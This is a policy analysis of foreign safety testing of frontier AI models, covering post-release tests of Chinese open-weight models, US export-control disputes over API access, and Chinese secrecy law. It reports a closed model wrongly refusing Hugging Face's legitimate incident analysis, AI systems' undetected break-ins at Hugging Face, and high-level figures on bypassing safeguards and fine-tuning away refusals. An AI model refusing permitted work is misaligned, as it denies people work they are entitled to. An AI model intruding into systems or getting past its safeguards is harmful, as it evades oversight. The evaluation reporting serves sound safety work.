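A foreign institute could avoid most of these difficulties by waiting until the model is public. An institute in London can download a Chinese model without asking permission once the developer publishes its weights. If an American company sells access to a closed model, a foreign tester can often buy an account. If tests after release find dangers in time for people to act on them, foreign access before release may not be worth the legal trouble and the risk of leaks.

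### The case for waiting

Published weights give a tester deeper access than developers normally give anyone before release. The tester can fine-tune the model, read its internal activity and send it as many prompts as their computers can handle. The developer can't see the prompts or quietly switch to a weaker version. Everyone has the same files, so the tester knows the results apply to the model people will use.

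Anyone can download many of the best Chinese models. One of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came fourth in an October 2026 ranking by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, three points behind the best American model, according to *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026).

The Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian made this an argument about who should judge AI risks. In its commentary of 22 October 2026, it said the United States believes AI is safe only in the hands of a few. It replied that institutes without the tens of thousands of chips needed to train a top model can still test one and reproduce its faults, and that open weights also let small teams develop safety tools cheaply.

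The argument about cost holds up well. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips. Running the model would take somewhat more chips than that, but far fewer than tens of thousands. Testing through an API can be cheaper still. If each exchange took 10,000 tokens of input and produced 2,000, the imagined test of 130,000 exchanges would cost about $3,200 at DeepSeek's listed prices for V4 Pro in May 2026, far less than the testers' salaries.

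Institutes outside the two leading countries already test models after release. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu), on 30 October 2026. It found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

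### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May. It ran the weights on rented cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. It then gave the model nine sets of tasks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the sets were not public, so DeepSeek is very unlikely to have trained on them.

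To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where every 200 extra points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

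CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own figures put it level with American models only two months old. The difference came mostly from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's model scored 97% on one mathematics set, where GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but 44% on CAISI's private programming test, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. This supports testing after release, because CAISI corrected DeepSeek's account of its own model without needing DeepSeek's help.

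CAISI's report on the next major Chinese model shows how long this can take. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July, and NIST (2026) published it on 17 July, 31 days after the release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model roughly six months behind the American frontier overall. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that required building a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

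CAISI could have done more with the weights. It tested the safeguards only through prompts and did not test a version of the model with its trained refusals removed. It acknowledged that anyone running the model on their own computers can remove those refusals, so its results are a lower bound on how easily criminals could misuse the model. Given what fine-tuning has revealed in other experiments, a public institute that has downloaded a model's weights should fine-tune the model as part of its testing.

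CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025, and tested Kimi K3 jointly with the British institute in July 2026. The main test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

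The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* questions these numbers. It suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that CAISI's DeepSeek report found a widening gap while an independent index shows the gap staying about the same. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, which addresses the suspicion that it picked tests to fit them, but it still decided which tests to include.

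No detailed Chinese rebuttal of CAISI's measurements appears to have been published by early December 2026. Chinese commentators have mostly objected to American motives. The magazine *Beijing Cultural Review*, for example, translated *Red Lines*, a 2026 report on Chinese AI by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its editors' introduction called the report a product of confrontational thinking that served to lobby the American state to suppress China. Such critics can point to parts of CAISI's mandate. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, which uses the body's new name, lists among its tasks evaluating "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards.

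### Chinese tests of American models

Shanghai AI Laboratory's July 2025 risk report covered Chinese and American models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. It set a "yellow line" for early warnings and a "red line" for intolerable risk. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion. The laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biology and chemistry. In February 2026 the laboratory published an update that covered five of the areas and used more complex hacking scenarios.

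Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, opened a platform for monitoring frontier models in November 2025. The first round covered 50 models from 15 developers in China, the United States and Europe. Concordia AI combined each model's scores for dangerous abilities and safeguards in four areas: hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

Chinese testers have less access to American models than American testers have to Chinese ones. Most leading American models are closed, and some developers refuse Chinese customers. A tester who gets an account uses the model with its filters on, so a refusal may hide what the model can do. When UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with closed American models, the developers' filters on those models were off. A Chinese institute using the public API would have got lower scores from the same models, and might have concluded that they were less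 dangerous than they are.

The model's abilities without its filters would matter if someone stole the weights, got around the filters, or worked at a company that used the unfiltered model. The public version is the right one to test for the risk from ordinary customers.

### What a late test misses

GLM-5.3 is the best example of a warning that came too late. When Z.ai announced the model in August 2026, it held back the weights for two weeks for safety work and gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) lists the universities and companies that tested it with Z.ai, all of them Chinese. They found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects, including Windows, macOS and Android. People in a rival country thus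 learned of flaws in American software before American agencies could test the model that found them, which is the situation American officials want to avoid with their own models.

The foreign results came after Z.ai had published the weights. On 17 September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. On 29 September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reported that simple techniques got around the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. In October the security company Irregular found that the model could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai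 and has reason to stress its faults, but the three findings are consistent about the model's strength.

Z.ai could not withdraw copies already downloaded. It could publish a safer version, but an attacker has no reason to switch to it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, estimates that removing the safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. The report also describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial companies in late September and early October. According to press accounts, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

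Chinese developers sometimes act on dangers they learn of before release. Before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Z.ai's delay is further evidence of this. An outside tester with early access could have checked whether Moonshot's reduction survived a little fine-tuning, the obvious way for an attacker to reverse it.

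Some Chinese developers now launch a model as a public service first and publish its weights days later. A foreign institute can therefore test the service before the weights are published, which cannot be undone.

| Model | Launch | Weights | Foreign assessment published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 16 June | 17 July, by CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July | 23 July, by UK AISI and CAISI |
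| GLM-5.3 | Mid-August | Two weeks later, as planned | 17 September, by CAISI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Late October | Promised by 4 November | None known |

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out and published their results four days ahead of the release. But they could run only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. Moonshot had no obligation to wait for the institutes or to respond, and it released the weights on schedule even though they had found that the safeguards didn't prevent attempts at hacking. An institute hoping to test in the few days before a model's weights are released needs its tests ready in advance, and preferably a promise from the developer to read the results before releasing the weights.

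Some dangers, like the attack on Hugging Face, appear long before a model is released. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (Just Security, 2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic noticed its own models' break-ins until days or weeks later. A developer that keeps its strongest model for its own research may never release it.

Testing after release also depends on Chinese developers continuing to publish their best models. Baidu already keeps ERNIE 5.0 closed. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If Beijing also abandoned its plan to license open releases automatically, foreign testers who had relied on downloads would have no agreement with any Chinese developer to use instead.

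### When the gap between rivals leaves time

Defenders of testing after release can reply that most Chinese models trail American ones by months. By the time a Chinese developer releases a model with a dangerous ability, American testers have usually seen that ability in an American model, and people have had time to prepare.

Estimates of the gap vary with the test. CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro covered all five subjects. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of July 2026 covered only hacking. On narrow tasks, it matched GLM-5.2, released in June, with an American model from February, a gap of four months. Another comparison matched GLM-5.2 with a model from the previous November, a gap of seven months. CNAS put the overall range at three to twelve months. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggested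 that the gap could reach nine months as the United States tightened export controls and cracked down on distillation. The House committees reached nearly the opposite conclusion that month, saying that nobody could safely assume a six-month gap in cybersecurity any longer.

The gap helped defenders in the case of GLM-5.3. About five months before Fasano and colleagues published their findings on GLM-5.3, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders, who used the head start to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Anyone who had fixed those flaws by September faced less risk from GLM-5.3.

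But the defenders got that time because someone examined the American model before its general release. If they had waited for CAISI's report on GLM-5.3, they would have started after the attackers had the weights. The reply therefore justifies testing a trailing model after release only if the leading model was tested before release.

Using a country's own older models to learn about another country's next one also works much better for Americans than for the Chinese. A Chinese institute can't learn about the next American model this way because the American model is usually ahead. American testers would have the same problem if a Chinese developer took the lead in some ability, and they might not know about that lead until the model was public.

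People must also be able to reduce the danger within a few months. Software companies can issue fixes, although many customers install them late. For biological weapons, the equivalent would be better screening of orders for genetic material, new vaccines or more protective equipment, most of which take years. *Red Lines* notes that DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, scored 38.6% on a test of practical virology, against a human average of 22.6%. Several months' warning of a much better model would help hospitals very little.

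The gap can also close quickly. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, which it had released two months earlier, and got all the improvement from further training. The new model more than doubled the old one's scores on tests of exploiting software flaws. Z.ai admits in *GLM-5.3*, its description of the model, that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". An institute's plans based on the gap UK AISI measured in July would have been out of date by the end of August.

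### Testing Chinese models instead of banning them

After the launch of Kimi K3, American officials discussed restricting the use of Chinese models in the United States. Just Security's commentary proposes instead that every sufficiently capable model, American or Chinese, should have to pass an assessment of its risks in hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control before companies could offer it on the American market. Regulators could later withdraw a model if continued testing revealed a new fault.

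The commentary leaves open who would do the testing. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has suggested an industry body under government supervision, like the one that regulates American stockbrokers. A proposed law, the Great American AI Act, would have CAISI run a network of approved auditors. The commentary favors a neutral international agency whose findings all governments accept, and suggests inviting China to help build it.

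A ban would have drawbacks that tests would not. Many American companies rely on Chinese open-weight models, and 179 AI companies signed a letter to the administration asking it not to restrict these models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack on it by OpenAI's systems, a closed American model misclassified its questions as hacking and refused to help, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own servers.

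The proposal would do more to protect American customers than to guard against attackers. A market rule could stop a cloud company in Virginia from offering an untested model, but it would not affect a criminal abroad who had downloaded the weights. The rule would be hard to enforce even in the United States, because companies can adapt and rename a downloaded model, and the House Homeland Security Committee found much of the existing use difficult to trace.

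Speed would also be a problem. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese release. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 a month after the model's release, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 took a week even though it covered only hacking. Three days would be enough to run prepared tests and spot an obvious danger, but not to decide whether to keep a product off the market.

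The proposal could, however, give a Chinese developer its first commercial reason to let American testers examine a model before release. A developer that wanted American customers on launch day would have to submit its model beforehand, or lose weeks of sales while it waited. It would probably object less to a neutral agency than to CAISI, which belongs to the department that could also put the developer on a trade blacklist. As Just Security points out, China already makes foreign and domestic providers pass a review before they offer AI services to its public, so Beijing could hardly object to the principle of requiring one. But China's review deals mainly with content, while American testers would ask to measure how well a Chinese model can hack.

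## Does American law treat a foreigner's query to a model as an export?

American law has no settled answer. For years the Commerce Department treated foreigners' use of software on an American server as a service outside its export rules. In June 2026 it told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use two of its models, then dropped the requirement before a court could rule on it. If a query is an export, Washington can demand a licence even for black-box access from London, or for a foreign employee of an American evaluator. If it isn't, the export rules mainly affect testers who want weights, source code or design documents. (China's draft rules avoid the problem by leaving API use out.)

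### What the export rules cover

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main American rules on exporting items that have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover physical goods, software and "technology", which means information for developing, producing or using an item. Both a blueprint for a jet engine and an engineer's spoken explanation of it count as technology.

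Under section 734.13, a company exports an item when it sends or takes it out of the United States, for example by emailing a file to London. It also exports technology or source code when it releases either to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and it counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A company in California that shows its design files to an Indian engineer in its office has exported them to India. Permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign persons, but people on work or student visas usually do.

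A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone tells them about it. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the June case, cites a 2016 rule in which BIS limited this definition. BIS explained that someone who sees an item briefly has not necessarily received its technology, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release.

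Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use, and many exports need none. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items, and a company can send an unlisted item to most countries without a licence. But an unlisted item is still subject to the rules, so BIS can restrict it for particular recipients or uses. Classifying a query as an export would therefore give BIS the power to restrict it, but would not in itself ban it.

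Section 734.7 excludes published technology and software, meaning any that anyone may obtain and pass on, from the export rules. This is why an American company can post a model's weights online for anyone to download, including people in China. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might have used this exception because so many people already had access to Fable. That seems doubtful, because customers could use the service but could not copy the model. The exception does not cover an unreleased model, even if the developer plans to publish the weights later.

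### Why cloud computing stayed outside

In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing power through the cloud is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that, under a series of such opinions, a company could host software on an American server and let foreigners use it remotely without exporting anything, provided they couldn't download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

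An evaluator with black-box access is in much the same position as someone in Toronto using an online spreadsheet, who sends in figures and gets back totals while the program stays on the server. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), companies relied widely on opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all of which were still on the BIS website at the end of June 2026.

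### The letter of 12 June 2026

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence for any export of its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The requirement covered access by any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). It couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, while its other models stayed available.

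The department used an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a specific export. BIS doesn't have to publish such a letter or ask for public comment first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department had used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before it wrote a public rule. It had never used one to keep every foreigner from using an AI model.

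The department cited two provisions, and neither fits the letter well. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. A Toronto hospital is not one of those users, but the letter covered its Canadian staff. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person on that basis. The department also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817, which authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. That provision might justify controlling the model, but it doesn't settle whether a customer who sends the model a prompt receives an export.

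The requirement applied to only one company. On 13 June, a researcher in Toronto could still ask OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a question she could no longer ask Fable. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that if the administration thought such limits were lawful and necessary, it should have applied them to other companies' models with advanced cyber abilities.

On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the organisations approved to use the model as American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure, so the exemption seems not to have helped foreign institutes. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for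 both models on 30 June, including for deemed exports. Anthropic had restored access to Fable worldwide by 1 July, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

HSF Kramer notes that during those weeks Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic now collects this information, it could comply with another such letter by cutting off only foreigners. The government could then keep a ban in place more easily, because American customers would not be complaining.

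### Does a query release anything?

The Harvard Law Review essay argues that American law does not treat a foreigner's query to a model as an export. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code. A Fable user sends a prompt over the internet and receives an answer, without seeing the model's weights, architecture or code. The answer reveals no more about how the model works than a spreadsheet's totals reveal about the program. The essay concludes that if nothing is released, the department had no authority to stop foreigners inside the United States from using the model.

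The department could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to a release, because a foreign developer can collect enough answers to train a copy. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this.

The essay answers by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write human-readable source code, which computers translate into object code to run. A skilled engineer can reverse-engineer object code into something like the source, though this is slow and difficult. Section 734.13 nevertheless excludes object code from deemed exports. The essay argues that a model's answers likewise shouldn't count as a release of the model just because someone could use them to distill it.

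The comparison works only for foreigners inside the United States, because BIS treats sending object code abroad as an export. A tester in London therefore can't rely on the exclusion, but can argue more simply that Anthropic's server sends neither source code nor object code to London.

The distillation reply is also a better argument for limiting how a foreign tester uses an account than for treating each query as an export. Copying a whole model takes a great many answers, so a rule against distillation would limit the number of queries or prohibit using the answers for training. The letter, however, required a licence even for a single question about Portuguese grammar.

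Export rules are hard to apply to model queries partly because they deal with one party transferring an identifiable item to another, as Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* points out, whereas a model on an API is always available to people everywhere.

### Could the answer itself be the export?

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, offers the government a better argument in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He distinguishes between a model's weights, its individual answers, and access to the running model. The 2018 act defines technology as information "necessary" for developing, producing or using an item. If a model gives a foreign user detailed instructions for building a hacking tool that is on the control list, those instructions might be controlled technology, and the user would clearly have received them.

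This theory would cover far fewer exchanges than the June letter. The regulations use "required" where the act uses "necessary", and they define "required" narrowly, as only the information peculiarly responsible for the item's controlled performance. A general explanation of computer networks would not qualify. An answer that only repeats a published paper would not qualify either, because the rules don't cover published information.

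The Harvard Law Review essay objects that the department licensed the models, not their answers, and never named the controlled items that the answers might help someone build. It adds that answers the model hasn't written yet are at most potential access, which BIS does not count as a release. Rozenshtein also distinguishes controlling dangerous answers from banning all foreign use. He writes that to justify a total ban, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the controlled answers. The government and the company disagreed about whether the filters were too weak.

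This theory matters more to evaluators than to ordinary customers, because evaluators ask for dangerous answers on purpose, often with the filters off. The control list already includes technology for developing "intrusion software" (software that gets past a computer's defences) and for producing certain dangerous pathogens. A British tester who got a new, working method for doing either from a model might have received a controlled export.

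The control on technology for intrusion software does not apply to vulnerability disclosure, which covers reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. A tester who helps a software maker repair a flaw that the model found could probably rely on this exemption. It less clearly covers a tester who asks the model for an attack only to measure how good the model is, since BIS wrote the exemption for people fixing faulty software.

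### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington, asking the judge to vacate the June letter. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) describes Legion's claim that the government exceeded its powers under the export control act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main law behind American sanctions. Legion also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which the sanctions law protects from control.

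Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, reports the dismissal in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No court decided whether a query is an export, and the dismissal left any power the department had unchanged.

The 2018 act will be an obstacle for anyone who sues over a future letter, because it exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary law on court review of federal agencies. A challenger can still argue that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, but a complaint that it gave poor reasons would probably fail. The company that receives the letter also has little desire to sue. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and thinks other companies may get faster results that way too.

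### What Congress and BIS did next

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access to items under its control. The House passed the bill in January 2026. It was still pending at the end of June and does not appear to have become law by early December. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today, since Congress would otherwise have no need to grant it. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

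Since 19 November 2026, a BIS rule has required companies to get a licence to export advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing power remotely to companies based in China or certain other countries. The licence applies to the chips and not to what the customer does with them, which is consistent with the old view that cloud computing is a service. But one clause comes close to regulating the service itself. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that already supply Chinese companies on this scale must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old position considerably without overturning it.

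The rule should rarely affect testing. Its threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H200 has about 15,800 units, so it takes roughly 760 of them to reach the threshold. A Chinese institute that rented 20 H200s abroad to test an open-weight model would use less than 3% of the threshold, though those chips could count toward the total of a data centre with large Chinese customers. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, so the numbers may change.

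### Weights are different from queries

Lawyers who doubt that a query counts as a release generally accept that handing over model weights is one. The Harvard Law Review essay calls access to weights "probably a technology release", and Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export controls.

For a time, the control list included some model weights. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the requirement as worldwide. BIS would by default have refused licences for China and other countries in the lowest of the rule's three tiers. China's October 2026 draft uses the same threshold.

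The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced the American control, as it confirms in its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The Trump administration had dropped the earlier rule in May 2025, and the November rule formally removed the entry for weights, number 4E091.

As of early December 2026, weights probably count as unlisted technology. An American developer could apparently send a copy of an unreleased model to the British institute without a licence. It might also be able to send one to a Chinese institute, if no restriction on the recipient or the use applied. Few developers would try this, both for commercial reasons and because BIS could forbid it by letter at short notice. Mayer Brown also points out that BIS could use 0Y521, a holding category in its list, to control models above a certain ability before it writes a permanent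 entry. Unlike a private letter, that threshold would be public.

### The Entity List and other limits on recipients

The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and people that BIS considers a risk to American security or foreign policy. A supplier usually needs a licence to send them anything subject to the EAR, even items that need no licence for anyone else, and BIS often reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial.

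The list already includes some Chinese organisations that matter for AI testing:

- Z.ai (Zhipu), since January 2025
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that builds and evaluates models, since March 2025
- the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, since December 2022
- several universities with military ties, including the National University of Defense Technology and Beihang University

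Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and Tsinghua University did not appear to be on the list at the end of June 2026. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) records no additions or removals in the first half of that year. BIS may have added names since, especially after the Treasury secretary threatened in July to list Chinese firms over distillation. A developer would therefore have to check the current list before agreeing to a test.

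A developer also has to know who is behind a tester. In July 2025 the American software company Cadence agreed to pay about $140 million in penalties and forfeitures, partly for sales to a customer that was an alias of the National University of Defense Technology. A rule that BIS published in September 2025 would extend the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed bodies. BIS suspended that rule until 10 November 2026 during trade talks with China. The rule was due to return then unless BIS acted again, so a developer dealing with a listed institute's subsidiary would need to check whether it was in force.

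The list restricts only what the EAR covers, so the Beijing Academy would need a licence for every prompt it sends to an American model if a query is an export, but not if it is a service. Even if no licence were needed, the developer might still refuse access under its own policy.

The list can also hinder American testers of Chinese models. Z.ai may give an American evaluator early access to a model without breaking American export rules, because the model is coming into the United States. But the evaluator might need a licence to send Z.ai its testing software or an unpublished technical report on how to fix the model. BIS could write an exemption for safety testing like the one it has for technical standards. Since 2022 it has let companies share some less sensitive technology and software with listed bodies while developing standards, so that American engineers can take part in the same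 meetings as Chinese ones.

Sanctions would be a more complete barrier. The Treasury can prohibit dealings with a foreign body under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which applies to services as well as goods. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. If it sanctioned a Chinese institute, an American developer would normally have to refuse the institute an account, whether or not a query is an export. The institute's best legal argument would be the protection for informational materials that Legion relied on.

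### What each reading means for a foreign evaluator

The table shows how the three readings would treat testers who send prompts to an unreleased American model through an API. It assumes that BIS has not sent the developer a letter like the one of 12 June.

| Tester | A query is a service | Some answers are controlled technology | Access is an export |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute in London | No licence | Possibly a licence for some hacking and biology answers | No licence, but BIS can require one |
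| Chinese institute not on the Entity List | No licence | Probably a licence for more of those answers | No licence, but BIS can require one |
| Chinese institute on the Entity List | No licence | A licence for any answer that is unpublished technology | A licence for every query |
| Foreign employee of an American evaluator | No licence | Depends on the answer and the person's nationality | No licence, but BIS can require one |

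The regulations and BIS's past opinions best support the service reading, but a British institute can't rely on it with much confidence. A developer that received another letter would probably comply first and dispute it afterward, as Anthropic did, and the test would be over before anyone settled the law. In September, the White House asked developers to keep new models from the institute, and it didn't need a letter to do so.

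Deeper access weakens the tester's legal position. Fine-tuning through an API still looks like a service if the new weights stay on the server. Measurements of the model's internal activity raise the same doubt as under the Chinese draft, because the tester would receive technology as well as a service if they revealed the architecture. Source code and design documents are technology however the rules are read, though most of this material is probably unlisted and so needs no licence for a British recipient.

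Working inside the United States does not exempt a foreign tester from export rules. If a developer shows its source code to a French evaluator in San Francisco, it has made a deemed export to France, just as if it had emailed the code to Paris. Neither normally needs a licence if the technology is not on the control list. But an evaluator with wide access to a company's internal documents could see more sensitive material. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips, and the control list covers technology for advanced chips. The developer would have to keep such files from some foreign evaluators even if it let them study the model freely. A visiting researcher still paid by a listed Chinese institute would be harder to admit, because what they learn may go back to their employer.

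The June letter had the harshest consequences for people in this position, including foreigners whom Anthropic had hired and vetted. Rozenshtein warned that a control on them could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. An American evaluator with foreign staff would have had to take them off any test of either model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that indirect use can count too, such as when an automated system sends a foreign employee's request to the model, so keeping those employees' names off the account would not have been enough. Evaluators run most of their tests through such systems, so they would have needed to control who could start a run and who could read the answers.

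British institutes also have foreign employees. When someone in London releases American technology to a colleague from a third country, the EAR can treat this as a deemed re-export to that country. The letter of 30 June expressly lifted the requirement for such cases, which suggests that the requirement had originally covered them. A developer lending weights or documents to a foreign institute would therefore need to know the nationalities of the people on the project as well as the institute's location.

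If BIS did require a licence, the timing could rule out a test before release. The regulations allow up to 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the president, far longer than evaluators usually get with an unreleased model. Miller & Chevalier found that applications were taking longer on average in 2025 and early 2026 than before. A developer could instead ask BIS for an advisory opinion on a planned test, which should take 30 days under the regulations. If BIS confirmed that a foreign evaluator's prompts are still a service, other developers could plan similar tests around that answer. If BIS refused to answer or disagreed, they would know to apply for licences months before a model was ready.

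## What Chinese data, secrecy and espionage laws allow a foreign evaluator to do

No Chinese law appears to forbid a foreign institute from testing an unreleased model. Suppose the Hangzhou developer and the British institute from the earlier example have dealt with the export rules. The model is closed, its training set contains no core or important data, and the institute has an account on the developer's servers. They still have to check each step of the test against Chinese laws on data, state secrets and espionage, and against narrower rules on surveys and software flaws. Most steps are probably lawful, but several of these laws are so broad that officials can decide after the test what they cover.

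### Receiving documents

The institute will first ask for documents, such as the design of the model's filters and the developer's own test results. The developer must make sure none of them contains a state secret. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), in force since 1 May 2024, defines a state secret as a matter with a vital bearing on national security and interests. Officials must have identified it through a legal procedure, and only a limited number of people may know it for a set time. The law lists science and technology as one of the fields it covers.

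A private company's technical papers don't usually meet this definition. According to the Chinese text in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024), central and provincial bodies can classify information at all three levels of secrecy, and city-level bodies can use the lower two. Other organisations need authorisation to classify information. The secrecy bureau's classification rules, in force since May 2025, prohibit officials from classifying trade secrets or anything already lawfully public, and normally require a visible mark on a secret document. Under secrecy law, a developer should therefore be able to safely share an unmarked paper it wrote about its own filters.

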